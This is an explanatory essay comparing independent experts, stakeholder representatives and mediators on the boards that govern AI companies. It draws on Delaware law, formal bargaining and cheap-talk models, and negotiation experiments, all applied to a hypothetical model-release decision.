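# Expert mediators or constituency representatives on the boards that govern AI organisations

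## The two kinds of board member and what a board does

Companies that develop AI, and the public bodies that oversee them, leave some of their largest decisions to boards. A *governing board* has the legal power to direct an organisation and to appoint or remove its chief executive. An *oversight body*, which may be called a committee, trust, panel or council, can review, advise or block, but does not run the organisation. People who set up either kind of board often choose members who know the subject and have no ties to anyone with an interest in the outcome, or members who represent the groups with a stake, such as investors, workers, users, governments and civil society.

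In an ordinary company the question hardly arises, because shareholders elect the directors. Karnofsky, in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* (2022), explains that some AI founders want a different arrangement because investors end up with most of the shares and these founders think their decisions could change the world. The usual alternatives also have faults. A nonprofit board often answers to nobody, and Karnofsky objects that it is very unclear who should take the place that shareholders or voters hold elsewhere. Founders who keep control permanently run something close to a dictatorship, and giving everyone on Earth a vote suits a small, young company badly.

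### One release decision, two boards

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its safety testers think the model would give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The research lead thinks the testers are too cautious and wants to release it before a competitor releases theirs. The question of whether to release the model goes to a board.

If the members are representatives, each arrives with a position. The investors' member wants the revenue. The staff's member wants the company to heed the testers, though many staff hold shares and would like the revenue as well. A consumer group wants access, and a digital rights group wants outside tests. They have to find terms that each can defend to the group they represent, even if they disagree about how likely an attack is. They might settle on access for vetted customers only, with an outside test before anyone else gets the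 model. If they can't agree, the company can still release the model if the rules allow release unless the board objects, but it has to wait if it needs the board's consent.

A board of independents would start from the evidence, asking how good the tests were and whether an attacker could get the same help from a model already on the market. The members might commission a second opinion and then vote on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. They could well end up with vetted access too. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe this option as structured access, in which the company keeps the model on its own servers, screens customers and can cut them off. But the independents would have chosen it because they thought it right, and the consumer group, if it disagreed, would have had no representative on the board.

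Which kind of board does better depends on the kind of disagreement. Experts have an advantage when people disagree about a fact, because a compromise between a good estimate and a bad one is usually worse than the good one. They have no such advantage when people disagree about who should bear a risk for whose benefit, since a security researcher has no more standing to decide that than a nurse does. Most release decisions involve both kinds of disagreement, which is a large part of why the argument over boards continues.

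### Representatives, experts and mediators

A *constituency representative* is a member chosen by a defined group or appointed to speak for it. An *independent expert* is appointed for their knowledge and lack of ties, and judges questions on their merits. US rules for federal advisory committees depend on this distinction. The Office of Government Ethics (2005) describes representatives as the voice of groups with a financial or other stake in the committee's subject, whereas members who count as government employees give their own best judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, most outside experts are classed as temporary employees, who are limited to 130 days' work in a year. Federal ethics rules apply differently to employees and representatives because representatives are appointed for the kind of stake that would disqualify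 an expert.

People with AI expertise are not always independent. The corporate lawyers Gesser, Juergens and Regner note in *Board Oversight of AI* that people who know AI well have often worked in the technology industry and may invest in AI companies or do business with them. They also worry that other directors will defer to the expert and stop asking questions. Their advice is for companies in general, and they think very few of these need an AI expert on the board. An AI developer is surely one of the few, and the conflicts of interest on its board are likely to be worse.

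An *expert mediator* has a different skill and, strictly speaking, no power. Under the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty on the settlement of commercial disputes, a mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but has no authority to impose one. Morris-Sharma, in a UN lecture on the treaty, contrasts this with arbitration, where an outsider decides. An independent expert who votes on a release is much closer to an arbitrator. In the example above, a mediator would keep any opinion of the model private, find out that the rights group cares most about the outside test and the investors most about the date, and build a package around those priorities.

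People confuse the two roles partly because of an influential theory of the company. Blair and Stout (2001), in *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board*, call directors "mediating hierarchs". They argue that shareholders, creditors, managers and employees all put things into a firm that they cannot easily take elsewhere, and lose if it does badly. In their view, a board that none of these groups controls can balance their claims. But this board also makes the final decisions, so its members mediate only in the sense that they weigh other people's interests. Blair and Stout acknowledge that directors whom nobody controls might do a poor job. They reply that people often behave in a trustworthy way without a threat of punishment if the social signals around them encourage it, so their defence relies heavily on those signals.

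Three questions about a board member are best asked separately: who picks the member, to whom the member owes loyalty, and whether the member's job is to judge, bargain or broker. The answer to one need not determine the others. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) recounts a feud in the Demoulas family's company, where sisters at odds with their brother, the chief executive, had over several years put three outside directors on a board of five. Those directors first acted as brokers, trying at length to settle matters with him. When he seemed ready to stage another employee walkout and customer boycott, they acted as judges and voted to remove him. Although the sisters had picked these directors and some of them consulted the sisters, the court found after a trial that they were not the sisters' agents and had not acted in bad faith.

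A member who speaks for a group can be a *delegate*, who follows the group's instructions, or a *trustee*, who uses personal judgement on its behalf. Edmund Burke drew this distinction in parliamentary politics in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgement rather than his obedience. On the release question, a staff delegate would vote as a staff meeting had voted, but a staff trustee who had since seen confidential test results could vote the other way and explain later.

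Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, also separate two reasons why people accept a decision. *Input legitimacy* depends on who took part and how, and *output legitimacy* on how well the decision works. Seating representatives should mainly add input legitimacy, and seating experts output legitimacy, though the match is loose. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* asks AI companies to try models that give stakeholders actual authority over decisions. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, an essay by Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas, includes a more modest demand, that decision-makers give reasons. Landemore and Tasioulas found those reasons missing when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023. A board of experts alone could meet this demand.

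### Why a nominated director is not a delegate

Company law almost never allows directors to act as delegates. Gelter and Helleringer observe that although investors, creditors or employees may select particular directors, legal rules tend to treat all directors alike once they take office. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, is strict about this. Three rulings in the spring of 2026, including Demoulas, tested the principle.

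In *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, holders of one class of preferred stock, Class A, had a right to their own director. The company then raised money on terms that abolished the seat. Under those terms, a sale at $1.2 billion would have returned 4 per cent of the Class A holders' investment, while every other class got its money back. The holders sued, arguing among other things that their director had an unwritten duty to vote against deals that hurt them. The Delaware courts recognise no such duty. Directors owe loyalty to the corporation and to its stockholders as a whole, whoever appointed them, and the judge reasoned that a contract to serve one class would give a director conflicting loyalties. The opinion cites an American Bar Association guidebook that applies the same rule to a director elected at the request of a union or a creditor, so the rule would also apply to a director in a workers'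 seat.

A nominee may therefore lawfully disobey the appointer, and obeying can expose the nominee to legal claims. In *Zync v. Porsche*, an investor's employee sat on a three-member board. The company alleged that he refused to act without the investor's approval, held up financing until the company had to close, and passed on competitors' confidential data. The company has not yet proved this at trial, but the judge let claims proceed against both the director and the investor.

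Nominated directors may still consult their appointer and take its side, according to Mayer Brown, so long as they act in good faith for the company and all its stockholders. An investor who wants firmer protection usually does better to hold a veto directly, by contract, than to give it to a director. Someone designing an AI board could do the same. If workers are to have a veto over military sales, for example, it is safer with a workers' body outside the boardroom than with the workers' director, who would have to use it for the good of the whole company. However, the Delaware provision that Mayer Brown refers to covers contracts with stockholders, so the workers might need to own shares first.

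In *Intruders in the Boardroom* (2013), Sepe proposes making undivided loyalty a default that companies could opt out of by appointing directors who serve only their sponsors. Delaware judges have not adopted this approach. The loyalty rule applies to a company's board of directors but not to an outside panel that only advises the company, so the panel's charter can let members take instructions.

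### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors must consider. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

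In July 2026 a Delaware judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek the best price when control of the company is sold, as directors of an ordinary company must. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had approved a deal that would lift two lenders' combined stake from 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders complained that the directors had not looked for the best price (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The judge reasoned that directors cannot both maximise the price and balance it against other things, so the duty, which lawyers call *Revlon* after an earlier case, does not apply. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) adds that the ruling left open a milder test, under which judges would ask whether the directors' balance was at least reasonable.

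These rules do more to free directors than to empower anyone else. Directors owe no duty to the affected people or to the intended beneficiaries as such. Only holders of at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). Directors are also protected if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, but a director who works for one party to a deal may well lose this protection, so the form suits independents better than representatives. Its directors have roughly the role Blair and Stout would give them, which is to weigh the claims of many people who had no say in choosing them.

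### The jobs of an AI board

Schuett and colleagues gave an early account of how an AI company might design an oversight body. They identify five choices: what the body is responsible for, whether it is inside or outside the company, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what money and information it gets. An outside body can bind the company by contract, though the worst legal consequence of defying it is having to pay money. An inside body gets more information but has less power, and management can dissolve it.

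Schuett and colleagues' advice on membership suits experts much better than representatives. They would have a formation committee choose the first members and let the board choose later ones itself, and they would never allow a member to be removed over a substantive decision. These rules protect experts, but they make representatives less answerable to their groups, which need the power to recall or replace them. Schuett and colleagues do want members from historically marginalised communities, but under these rules the communities would not choose those members themselves.

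A board's possible responsibilities include advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting the company's ethical principles, and hearing whistleblowers. A governing board can also hire and fire the chief executive. The US Department of Commerce (2017) tells officials who set up an advisory committee to decide its purpose first, then choose experts or representatives to match. That order seems right for AI boards too.

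- **Appointing the chief executive.** Investors in start-ups commonly take board seats partly for this power, as Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe. Technical knowledge helps less here than the confidence of people who can walk away, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. That favours giving those people a voice, or at least sounding them out.
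- **Halting a release.** The board needs people who can read test results quickly and who gain nothing from the launch. Voting rules matter as much as membership. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, and where release is the default, inaction means release.
- **Settling value conflicts.** How much risk is acceptable, and how fair is fair enough? Expertise can inform these questions but cannot answer them, so representatives have their best claim here, and a mediator has something to do.
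- **Ruling on complaints.** A member who speaks for one side would be judge in that side's cause. Independents fit best, and a whistleblower in particular needs someone whom management does not control.

A company could meet these needs with several bodies, or with one board and several committees. Larger boards have room for more kinds of people but agree less easily. Existing bodies differ in much the same way, though none of the six below seats anyone as a mediator.

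| Body | Who picks the members | Kind of member | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Sitting directors | Mostly independents | Appointing the business arm's directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees | Independents | Electing company directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own committee proposes, trustees appoint | Independent experts | Ruling on content disputes |
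| Board of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator | Member firms elect some, the board appoints others | Hybrid of industry and public members | Governing the regulator |
| Advisory forum under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | Mainly stakeholder representatives | Advising |
| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | Independent experts | Advising and raising alerts about risky models |

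## What formal models say about mediators, advocates and delegates

None of those six bodies has a mediator, so they provide no evidence on what one would add, but theory provides some. Economists and political scientists have built small mathematical models of people with different information and different goals, and have worked out how much these people would tell one another and what they would decide. The models leave out most of what happens on a real board, but this simplicity lets the modeller change a single feature, for example by adding a neutral go-between, and calculate the difference.

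### Advice from people with a stake

Much of this work goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which one person knows something, another has to decide, and the two want somewhat different outcomes. At an AI company, the research staff might know how widely it is safe to offer a new model, while the board has to choose how widely to offer it. Suppose the staff would always offer the model a little more widely than the board would if it had the same facts. Economists call what the staff tell the board *cheap talk*, because the staff can say anything, can't prove it, and face no penalty for lying.

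If the board took precise claims at face value, the staff would exaggerate, so the board can believe only vague claims. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the informed side (here, the staff) reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more information the informed side can convey.

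The right level of access, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (no access) to 1 (open release). The board picks a level y and loses (y − θ)². The staff lose (y − θ − b)², so they prefer θ + b, where b is their bias. With b = 0.1, the most the staff can convey in one message is whether θ is below or above 0.3. The board then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the staff would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they gain nothing by misreporting. The board's average loss is 0.0308. Without advice, it would always pick 0.5 and lose an average of 1/12, or 0.0833.

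*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) adds a neutral mediator to this model. The mediator hears the staff in private and makes a recommendation, which the board can ignore. The best possible mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3, or 0.0300, which is hardly better than one round of direct talk.

The mediator achieves even this by adding noise. For b = 0.1, under the formulas of Goltsman and colleagues, the mediator recommends 0.1 if the staff report a θ below 0.04, 0.18 if it lies between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. But in about one case in 126, the mediator ignores the report and recommends 0.1. Without those random cases, the board would infer from a recommendation for the lowest range that θ was about 0.02, and would allow almost nothing. Staff with a θ near 0.04 would then exaggerate to be allowed more. Because θ is sometimes high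 when the recommendation is low, the board is willing to go as far as 0.1, and the staff have no reason to exaggerate. A mediator who only passed on or withheld what the staff said would add nothing, since the staff could do that themselves.

At this level of bias the two sides don't need the mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds of direct talk do just as well when b is 1/8 or less. With b = 0.1, the staff first say whether θ is above 0.2, and at the same moment both sides name a number. The two numbers together serve as a random draw. If θ is below 0.2, the board picks 0.1. If it is above, the draw ends the talk with probability 4/9 and the board picks 0.6. Otherwise the staff say whether θ is above 0.4, and the board picks 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it is not. The average loss is again 0.0300. A mediator does better than any fixed number of rounds of direct talk only when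 b is between 1/8 and 1/2.

Much larger gains come from changing who decides. In arbitration, the last arrangement Goltsman and colleagues consider, the third party's choice binds the board. The best rule lets the staff choose whatever they want up to a cap of 1 − b, here 0.9, rather than splitting the difference between staff and board. When θ is below 0.8, the staff choose θ + 0.1, so the board loses 0.01 each time. Above 0.8, they choose the cap, and the board loses less on average. The board's average loss is therefore b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³, which simplifies to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.0087.

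| Arrangement | Board's average loss when b = 0.1 | Board's average loss when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| One round of direct talk | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Staff decide, up to a cap | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

With a bias of 0.1, who holds authority matters far more than whether a neutral mediator helps the board and staff communicate. Replacing one round of talk with the best mediator reduces the loss by less than 3 per cent, while handing the decision to the staff reduces the remaining loss by 71 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from the transfer itself, since the loss would be only 0.01 even without a cap. The board loses a little because the staff's preferences differ slightly from its own, but it gains much more because the staff know θ and the board doesn't.

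This shouldn't persuade anyone to let AI companies regulate themselves. The comparison depends on b, and the advantage narrows as b grows: at 0.3 the mediator saves 16 per cent compared with one round of talk, and handing over authority a further 23 per cent. From 0.5 upwards the board might as well ignore the staff. A real board doesn't know b, and staff with shares in the company have every reason to understate it. The board also has to keep its promise. If the staff choose 0.5, the board can work out that θ is 0.4, and will want to overrule them. Once the staff expect that, they stop choosing honestly and the gain disappears. So the arrangement needs something firmer than the board's good intentions, such as a charter that lets staff approve releases below a fixed risk threshold and sends everything else to the board. (Economists call such a transfer delegation. It has nothing to do with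 the delegate who votes as a group instructs.)

### Mediation when either side might walk away

On a board of representatives, several sides have private information, and any of them may prefer an open fight to a poor settlement. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models this with two countries that might go to war, but the fight could equally be a lawsuit between investors and a foundation, or a walkout by staff.

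Two sides are dividing something worth 1, and a fight would shrink it to w. Each side is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows only its own strength. Equal opponents who fight expect w/2 each, but a strong side expects pw against a weak one, which is more than 1/2. Hörner and colleagues summarise the model with two ratios. The first is the odds of being strong, λ = q/(1 − q). The second, γ = (pw − 1/2)/(1/2 − w/2), is what a strong side gains over an equal split by fighting a weak opponent, divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one. If λ is at least as large as γ, strong opponents are common enough that both sides accept an equal split. If λ is smaller, a strong side expects more from fighting than from an equal split.

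If w = 0.8, p = 0.75 and q = 0.4, then λ is 0.67 and γ is 1. A strong side expects 0.6 from fighting a weak opponent and 0.4 from fighting a strong one. Its average is 0.52, so it rejects an equal split, which would give it 0.5. If the two sides exchange no information, at best they still fight 40 per cent of the time.

An arbitrator who can impose terms does much better. Two weak sides get half each, and a strong side facing a weak one gets 57.5 per cent. When both sides say they are strong, the arbitrator gives them half each in only 37.5 per cent of those cases and otherwise lets them fight. Without the risk of a fight, every weak side would claim to be strong. Fights occur in 10 per cent of all cases.

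A mediator can't copy this, because a strong side offered 0.575 would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.6. The mediator instead offers it 0.6 three-quarters of the time and an equal split the rest of the time, which still averages 0.575. Two strong sides are also offered an equal split, so a strong side that receives this offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak. In this example the opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the strong side accepts, because a fight would bring it 0.5 on average, no more than the offer. Fights again occur in 10 per cent of cases. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, a mediator who can only recommend a settlement prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can impose one. If the two sides instead tell each other their strength directly in a single session, the paper's formulas give fights in just over 13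 per cent of cases.

Both conditions behind this result are hard for a board to meet. The mediator has to hear each side alone and keep what they say confidential, which is awkward if fellow members expect to see everything. The mediator also has to be able to quit. In the example, when both sides are strong, the mediator has to leave them at an impasse 62.5 per cent of the time, despite knowing that both would be better off with half each than with a fight. A sitting director with a duty to the company could hardly do that. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediators who can't commit to quitting do no better than direct talk. An outside mediator hired by the board for one dispute seems more likely to meet both conditions than a permanent member.

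### Whether the mediator should be neutral

Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator is unbiased and has no independent information. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) considers a mediator who has such information and uses it to warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to give this warning even when it is false, because concessions make a fight less likely. The listener therefore discounts the warning. A mediator who partly shares the listener's interests would rather avoid a needless concession, so the listener can believe the warning.

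Kydd gives two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain, and the generals didn't believe him. In 1999 Russia, which leaned towards Serbia, told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Two cases are weak evidence, and Kydd cites a rival account of Milosevic's decision in which the invasion threat didn't matter.

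In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) give an example in which two sides divide something worth 1. The first side makes a single offer, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first side would win a fight 40 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost the second side either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second side knows which. If the first side asks for 0.5, the second always accepts. If it asks for 0.9, the second accepts only if its costs are high, and otherwise they fight and the first side gets 0.3 on average. Asking for 0.9 therefore yields an average of 0.6, which is more than the certain 0.5, so the first side does so and they fight half the time.

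A mediator now joins, with a separate source of information about the second side's costs that is right four times in five. If the first side trusted the mediator's reports, it would ask for 0.9 when told that costs were high and 0.5 when told that they were low, and the chance of a fight would fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. But when the source indicates high costs, passing this on brings a one in five chance of a fight, while falsely reporting low costs brings none, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always report low costs. The first side then ignores the reports, and the chance of a fight returns to 50 per cent.

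A mediator with enough bias towards the first side will be honest with it. Suppose the mediator values each unit of the first side's share at β and loses c if there is a fight. Passing on a report of high costs is worth 0.8β − 0.2c to the mediator and lying is worth 0.5β, so the mediator has no reason to lie once β is at least two-thirds of c. In Kydd's fuller model the bias can also be too strong, because a mediator who cares more about the first side's interests than that side does would hide a real danger of a fight.

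Fey and Ramsay accept this logic but ask where the mediator's information comes from. If it comes from the second side, that side will bluff to the mediator as it would to its opponent. They prove that a mediator without an independent source changes nothing in any bargaining where each side can choose to fight and is unsure only of the other's costs. The result holds for every kind of bias and every procedure, including private meetings. They also reanalysed records of international disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information, without a source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

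The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model, by contrast, has no outside source of information but still prevents fights, because the sides are unsure who would win. A side's willingness to fight therefore depends on its opponent's strength, and the mediator can use that uncertainty. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the sides are unsure how much a fight would hurt the other side. That affects what a side should offer, but not what it would get from fighting.

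A board chair could use the same distinction. If investors and staff disagree about a release and neither knows whether a court or regulator would back them, confidential mediation might help, because each side's prospects depend on the strength of the other's case. But if the investors only want to know how many staff would really resign, a mediator who asks the staff will hear the same threats as everyone else. The mediator would need another source to learn more, such as an anonymous survey or figures on who has been applying for jobs elsewhere.

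Others have found ways for a mediator to be believed without taking sides. Fey and Ramsay note that in a model by Rauchhaus, which defines bias differently, an impartial mediator can be credible under some conditions. They add that in their own example a neutral mediator with perfect information could be honest, because telling the truth would never lead to a fight. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) argues that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because a free press is more likely to expose it. A mediator who works for years with the same AI companies would have a comparable reason to be honest.

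Bias towards one side can also be a handicap. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) studies mediators who have to convince two parties that they can trust each other. A mediator biased towards one side fails at this, and so does one who only wants cooperation. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not be too averse to conflict. That description fits a respected insider better than a professional neutral, and a board might find such a person among its own representatives.

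### Partisans who look for evidence

Boards also need people to find things out, and representatives may do this better than neutral experts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. They assume that an organisation often can't see how hard people looked, and can reward them only according to its final decision.

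In a simplified version, a board has a plan for a release. There may be evidence for tightening the plan and evidence for loosening it. Searching for either kind takes one unit of effort and succeeds with probability x. If only one kind turns up, the board changes the plan in that direction. If both or neither turn up, the board keeps the plan.

Suppose one neutral person has to do both searches. Their bonus has to depend on a change to the plan, because a bonus for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. But the second search may turn up evidence that cancels out the first. One search produces a change with probability x, and two with probability 2x(1 − x), so the second adds only x(1 − 2x). With x = 0.3 it adds 0.12, and the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or 8.33, to make the second search worth the effort. The board then pays 3.5 on average for two units of work. If x is 0.5 or more,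 no bonus of this kind will get the second search done, because searching again doesn't make a change more likely. A neutral person who found both kinds of evidence would also be tempted to hide one to get the bonus.

With two advocates, the board pays each a bonus only if the plan changes in that advocate's direction, which has probability x(1 − x), or 0.21. A bonus of 4.76 is enough to get each advocate to search, and the board pays 2 on average for the same two searches. Each advocate is willing to search even though the other's success might cancel out their own, because doing nothing earns nothing.

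*Partisan Advocates*, in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the argument to contracts that reward the information itself, and concludes that people who already favour an outcome cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they advocate for opposing sides. An AI board wouldn't normally pay bonuses for evidence, but the point still applies, because a digital rights group will look for signs of harm, and an investor for signs of demand, without being paid to. An expert who cares about a reputation for careful work might also look for evidence on both sides, but the simple version of the argument leaves out that motive.

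In these models, advocates bring evidence to a decision-maker, as lawyers do in court, but don't vote. The argument therefore supports giving representatives a budget and a hearing more clearly than giving them seats. It also depends on having advocates on both sides. If the company can pay for forty analysts and the rights group for one, the board will mostly see the company's evidence.

Advocates may still slant what they report. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's set-up to two experts who both know θ exactly. Each has a known bias, and they speak publicly, one after the other. They never reveal everything, but whether the second expert helps the decision-maker depends on the direction of the biases.

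If both experts are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing, and the board should ask only the less biased one. A second opinion can even do harm. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the experts' biases are 1/40 and 1/9 in the same direction, and the equilibrium they describe leaves the board with an average loss of about 0.025, when the less biased expert alone could have reduced it to about 0.008. Gesser, Juergens and Regner worry that people who know AI well tend to have ties to the industry. By the model's logic, three technical members who all gain from faster releases may be no more useful than whichever of them gains least.

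If the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both generally helps, even when neither would reveal anything useful alone. Over part of the range they reveal θ completely, because each has a reason to expose the other's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan later showed that letting the experts reply to each other can lead them to reveal it over the whole range. The gain disappears when both experts are extremists, or when an extremist speaks last. A board that wants honest advice should therefore pick opponents who are not too far from its own position, and let the more moderate one speak last. A group that has to choose its own spokesperson may well send its firmest advocate instead.

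### How the voting rule changes the odds

These models have a single decision-maker or two bargainers, but a board has to turn many members' views into one decision. Suppose five representatives each accept a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the board needs unanimity, the proposal passes with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With ten representatives, that falls to 11 per cent. If three votes out of five are enough, the proposal passes 94 per cent of the time.

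A large board of representatives that decides by consensus will therefore often reach an impasse, even when every member is fairly easy to please. The value of a mediator also depends on the voting rule. Suppose a skilled mediator improves a proposal so that each member's probability of accepting it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. On a board of five, the chance of agreement rises from 33 to 59 per cent under unanimity, but only from 94 to 99 per cent under majority rule. A board's designers so have much less reason to pay for mediation if a bare majority can decide.

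The same arithmetic applies to experts, but the probability is now each expert's chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe. If that chance is 0.8 and five experts judge independently, a majority is right 94 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet set out the reasoning behind this result in 1785. A majority would still approve an unsafe model about 6 per cent of the time. If release needs all five votes, an unsafe model is approved about once in 3,000 cases, but a safe one is approved only 33 per cent of the time. The right rule depends on how much worse a bad release is than a needless delay, which is a value judgement.

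Real boards don't meet nearly any of these assumptions. Votes are not independent, because members read the same papers, talk beforehand and often follow the chair. If all five always voted alike, the proposal would pass 80 per cent of the time under either rule, so the figures of 33 and 94 per cent exaggerate the gap. Shared mistakes matter more for experts, because five people who trust the same flawed safety test are about as reliable as one.

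The proposal can also change, because a chair who expects a refusal will amend the text or trade a concession on another issue. The board therefore fails to reach unanimity less often than the calculation suggests. But since a single refusal can block everything, any member may hold out for a better deal. Experts may vote against their own judgement for a different reason. When release needs all five votes, a doubtful expert's vote matters only if the other four are in favour. That expert may reasonably conclude that the other four know something relevant, and vote for release.

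How far a proposal can win members over also depends on whether they sit as trustees or as delegates. A delegate has to consult the group before changing a vote, so if the group can't change its position in time, neither evidence nor a mediator will change the vote. Unanimity among delegates is therefore the hardest combination to make work, and a board that wants it would do well to give its members some discretion or time to consult.

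## Laboratory experiments on representatives and mediators

Formal models assume that people work out their best strategy and stick to it. To test how closely people do this, experimenters have asked volunteers to bargain for themselves, for a group or through a mediator, often for real money. Most of these negotiations have two sides that must both agree, so they resemble a board that decides by consensus more than one that votes.

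### Bargaining for someone else

Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, studied the sale of a property. When an agent took part, the price was higher than when buyer and seller dealt directly, but more negotiations ended in impasse. A mediator, who should favour neither side, had no effect on the price.

The impasses may reflect estate agents' usual commissions rather than loyalty to their clients. A commission alone can prevent a sale. Suppose a seller will accept 200,000 and a buyer will pay up to 205,000. They can agree directly, but if an agent takes 6 per cent of the price, the seller needs about 212,800 to keep 200,000, which is more than the buyer will pay. In another study, Bazerman and colleagues found that agents' commissions were a smaller share of the price when there was less room for agreement between buyer and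 seller, which suggests that the fee is part of the bargaining. A board member who represents workers or investors at an AI organisation earns no commission on a compromise, so this experiment is weak evidence that representatives would deadlock a board.

A later experiment is closer to a board's situation. In *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict* (2012), Lingo, Fisher and McGinn compared people who bargained for themselves, people who each acted for a team of three, and whole teams of three. They recruited 108 people through university advertisements and ran 34 negotiations between a town council and a logging company, with nine between individuals, 15 between agents and ten between teams. Everyone prepared for 15 minutes and then had up to half an hour to settle five issues. The two sides wanted the same thing on one issue and opposite things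 on another. Two more issues allowed a trade, because each side cared more about a different one. On the last, the best joint result came from an option that neither side would have chosen for itself.

Individuals, agents and teams did not differ significantly in the total value of their deals or in how evenly the two sides shared it. Individuals trusted the other side slightly more afterwards (5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for agents and 4.5 for teams), but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. With so few negotiations of each kind, the experiment could have detected only large effects, so it does not prove that representation is harmless.

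In the recordings, individuals most often worked together on the problem. When agents negotiated, one most often haggled while the other tried to cooperate. Teams tended to change their approach during the talks, and when talks turned hostile they often recovered after someone suggested a different way of working. Haggling on both sides led to the most unequal deals. These patterns depend partly on the researchers' judgement, since only one of the three people who coded the transcripts was unaware of what the researchers expected. Still, they suggest that a board of representatives could take the simple precaution of agreeing how to work through a problem before anyone states a position.

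An impasse can also be the right result. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports two experiments on a property sale in which the parties' interests were so far apart that both did best to walk away. In one experiment, teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone. If an AI board can't agree to release a model, and the model stays unreleased as a result, that may be better than a compromise everyone could sign. The rate of impasse is therefore a poor measure of a board's quality unless one also knows what happens when the board doesn't agree.

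### What answering to a group does

The psychologists Blake and Mouton argued that loyalty to a group largely explains why its negotiators refuse to compromise. Druckman tested this idea in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1993) by combining the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments spanning 25 years. Some of these experiments compared negotiators who had to answer to a group with negotiators who spoke only for themselves. Others varied the deadline, the audience, the distance between the opening positions, or how the two sides had prepared.

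Druckman expressed each effect as a correlation, which is 0 if a condition has no influence and 1 if it explains everything. Speaking for a group made negotiators less willing to yield (average correlation 0.24) and slower to settle (0.26). The effect on yielding ranked seventh of the eight he compared. The two strongest, at 0.39 each, came from preparing a strategy beforehand and from approaching the talks as a contest. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, representation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in how far people yield, and each of the two strongest factors for about 15 per cent.

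Constituency pressure is real, but weaker than Blake and Mouton believed. The representatives they studied also differed from other negotiators in how they prepared and how competitive they felt, and Druckman thinks they mistook the effects of those differences for effects of group loyalty. His average correlation rises to 0.30 without one unusual experiment, which found that representatives yielded more than people who bargained for themselves.

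The pressure arises because a representative has to satisfy two audiences. Suppose the staff's representative and the investors' representative are negotiating over the release of a model. The staff's representative has to persuade the investors' representative, but also has to keep the confidence of colleagues who aren't in the room. Those colleagues can't easily tell a wise concession from a weak one, but they can see whether their representative opened with a strong demand and held to it, so toughness is the simplest way to prove loyalty. Lingo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents used threats and pressure to show concern for the people they represented. The investors' representative has the same reason to be tough, and each takes the other's toughness as a reason to be tougher.

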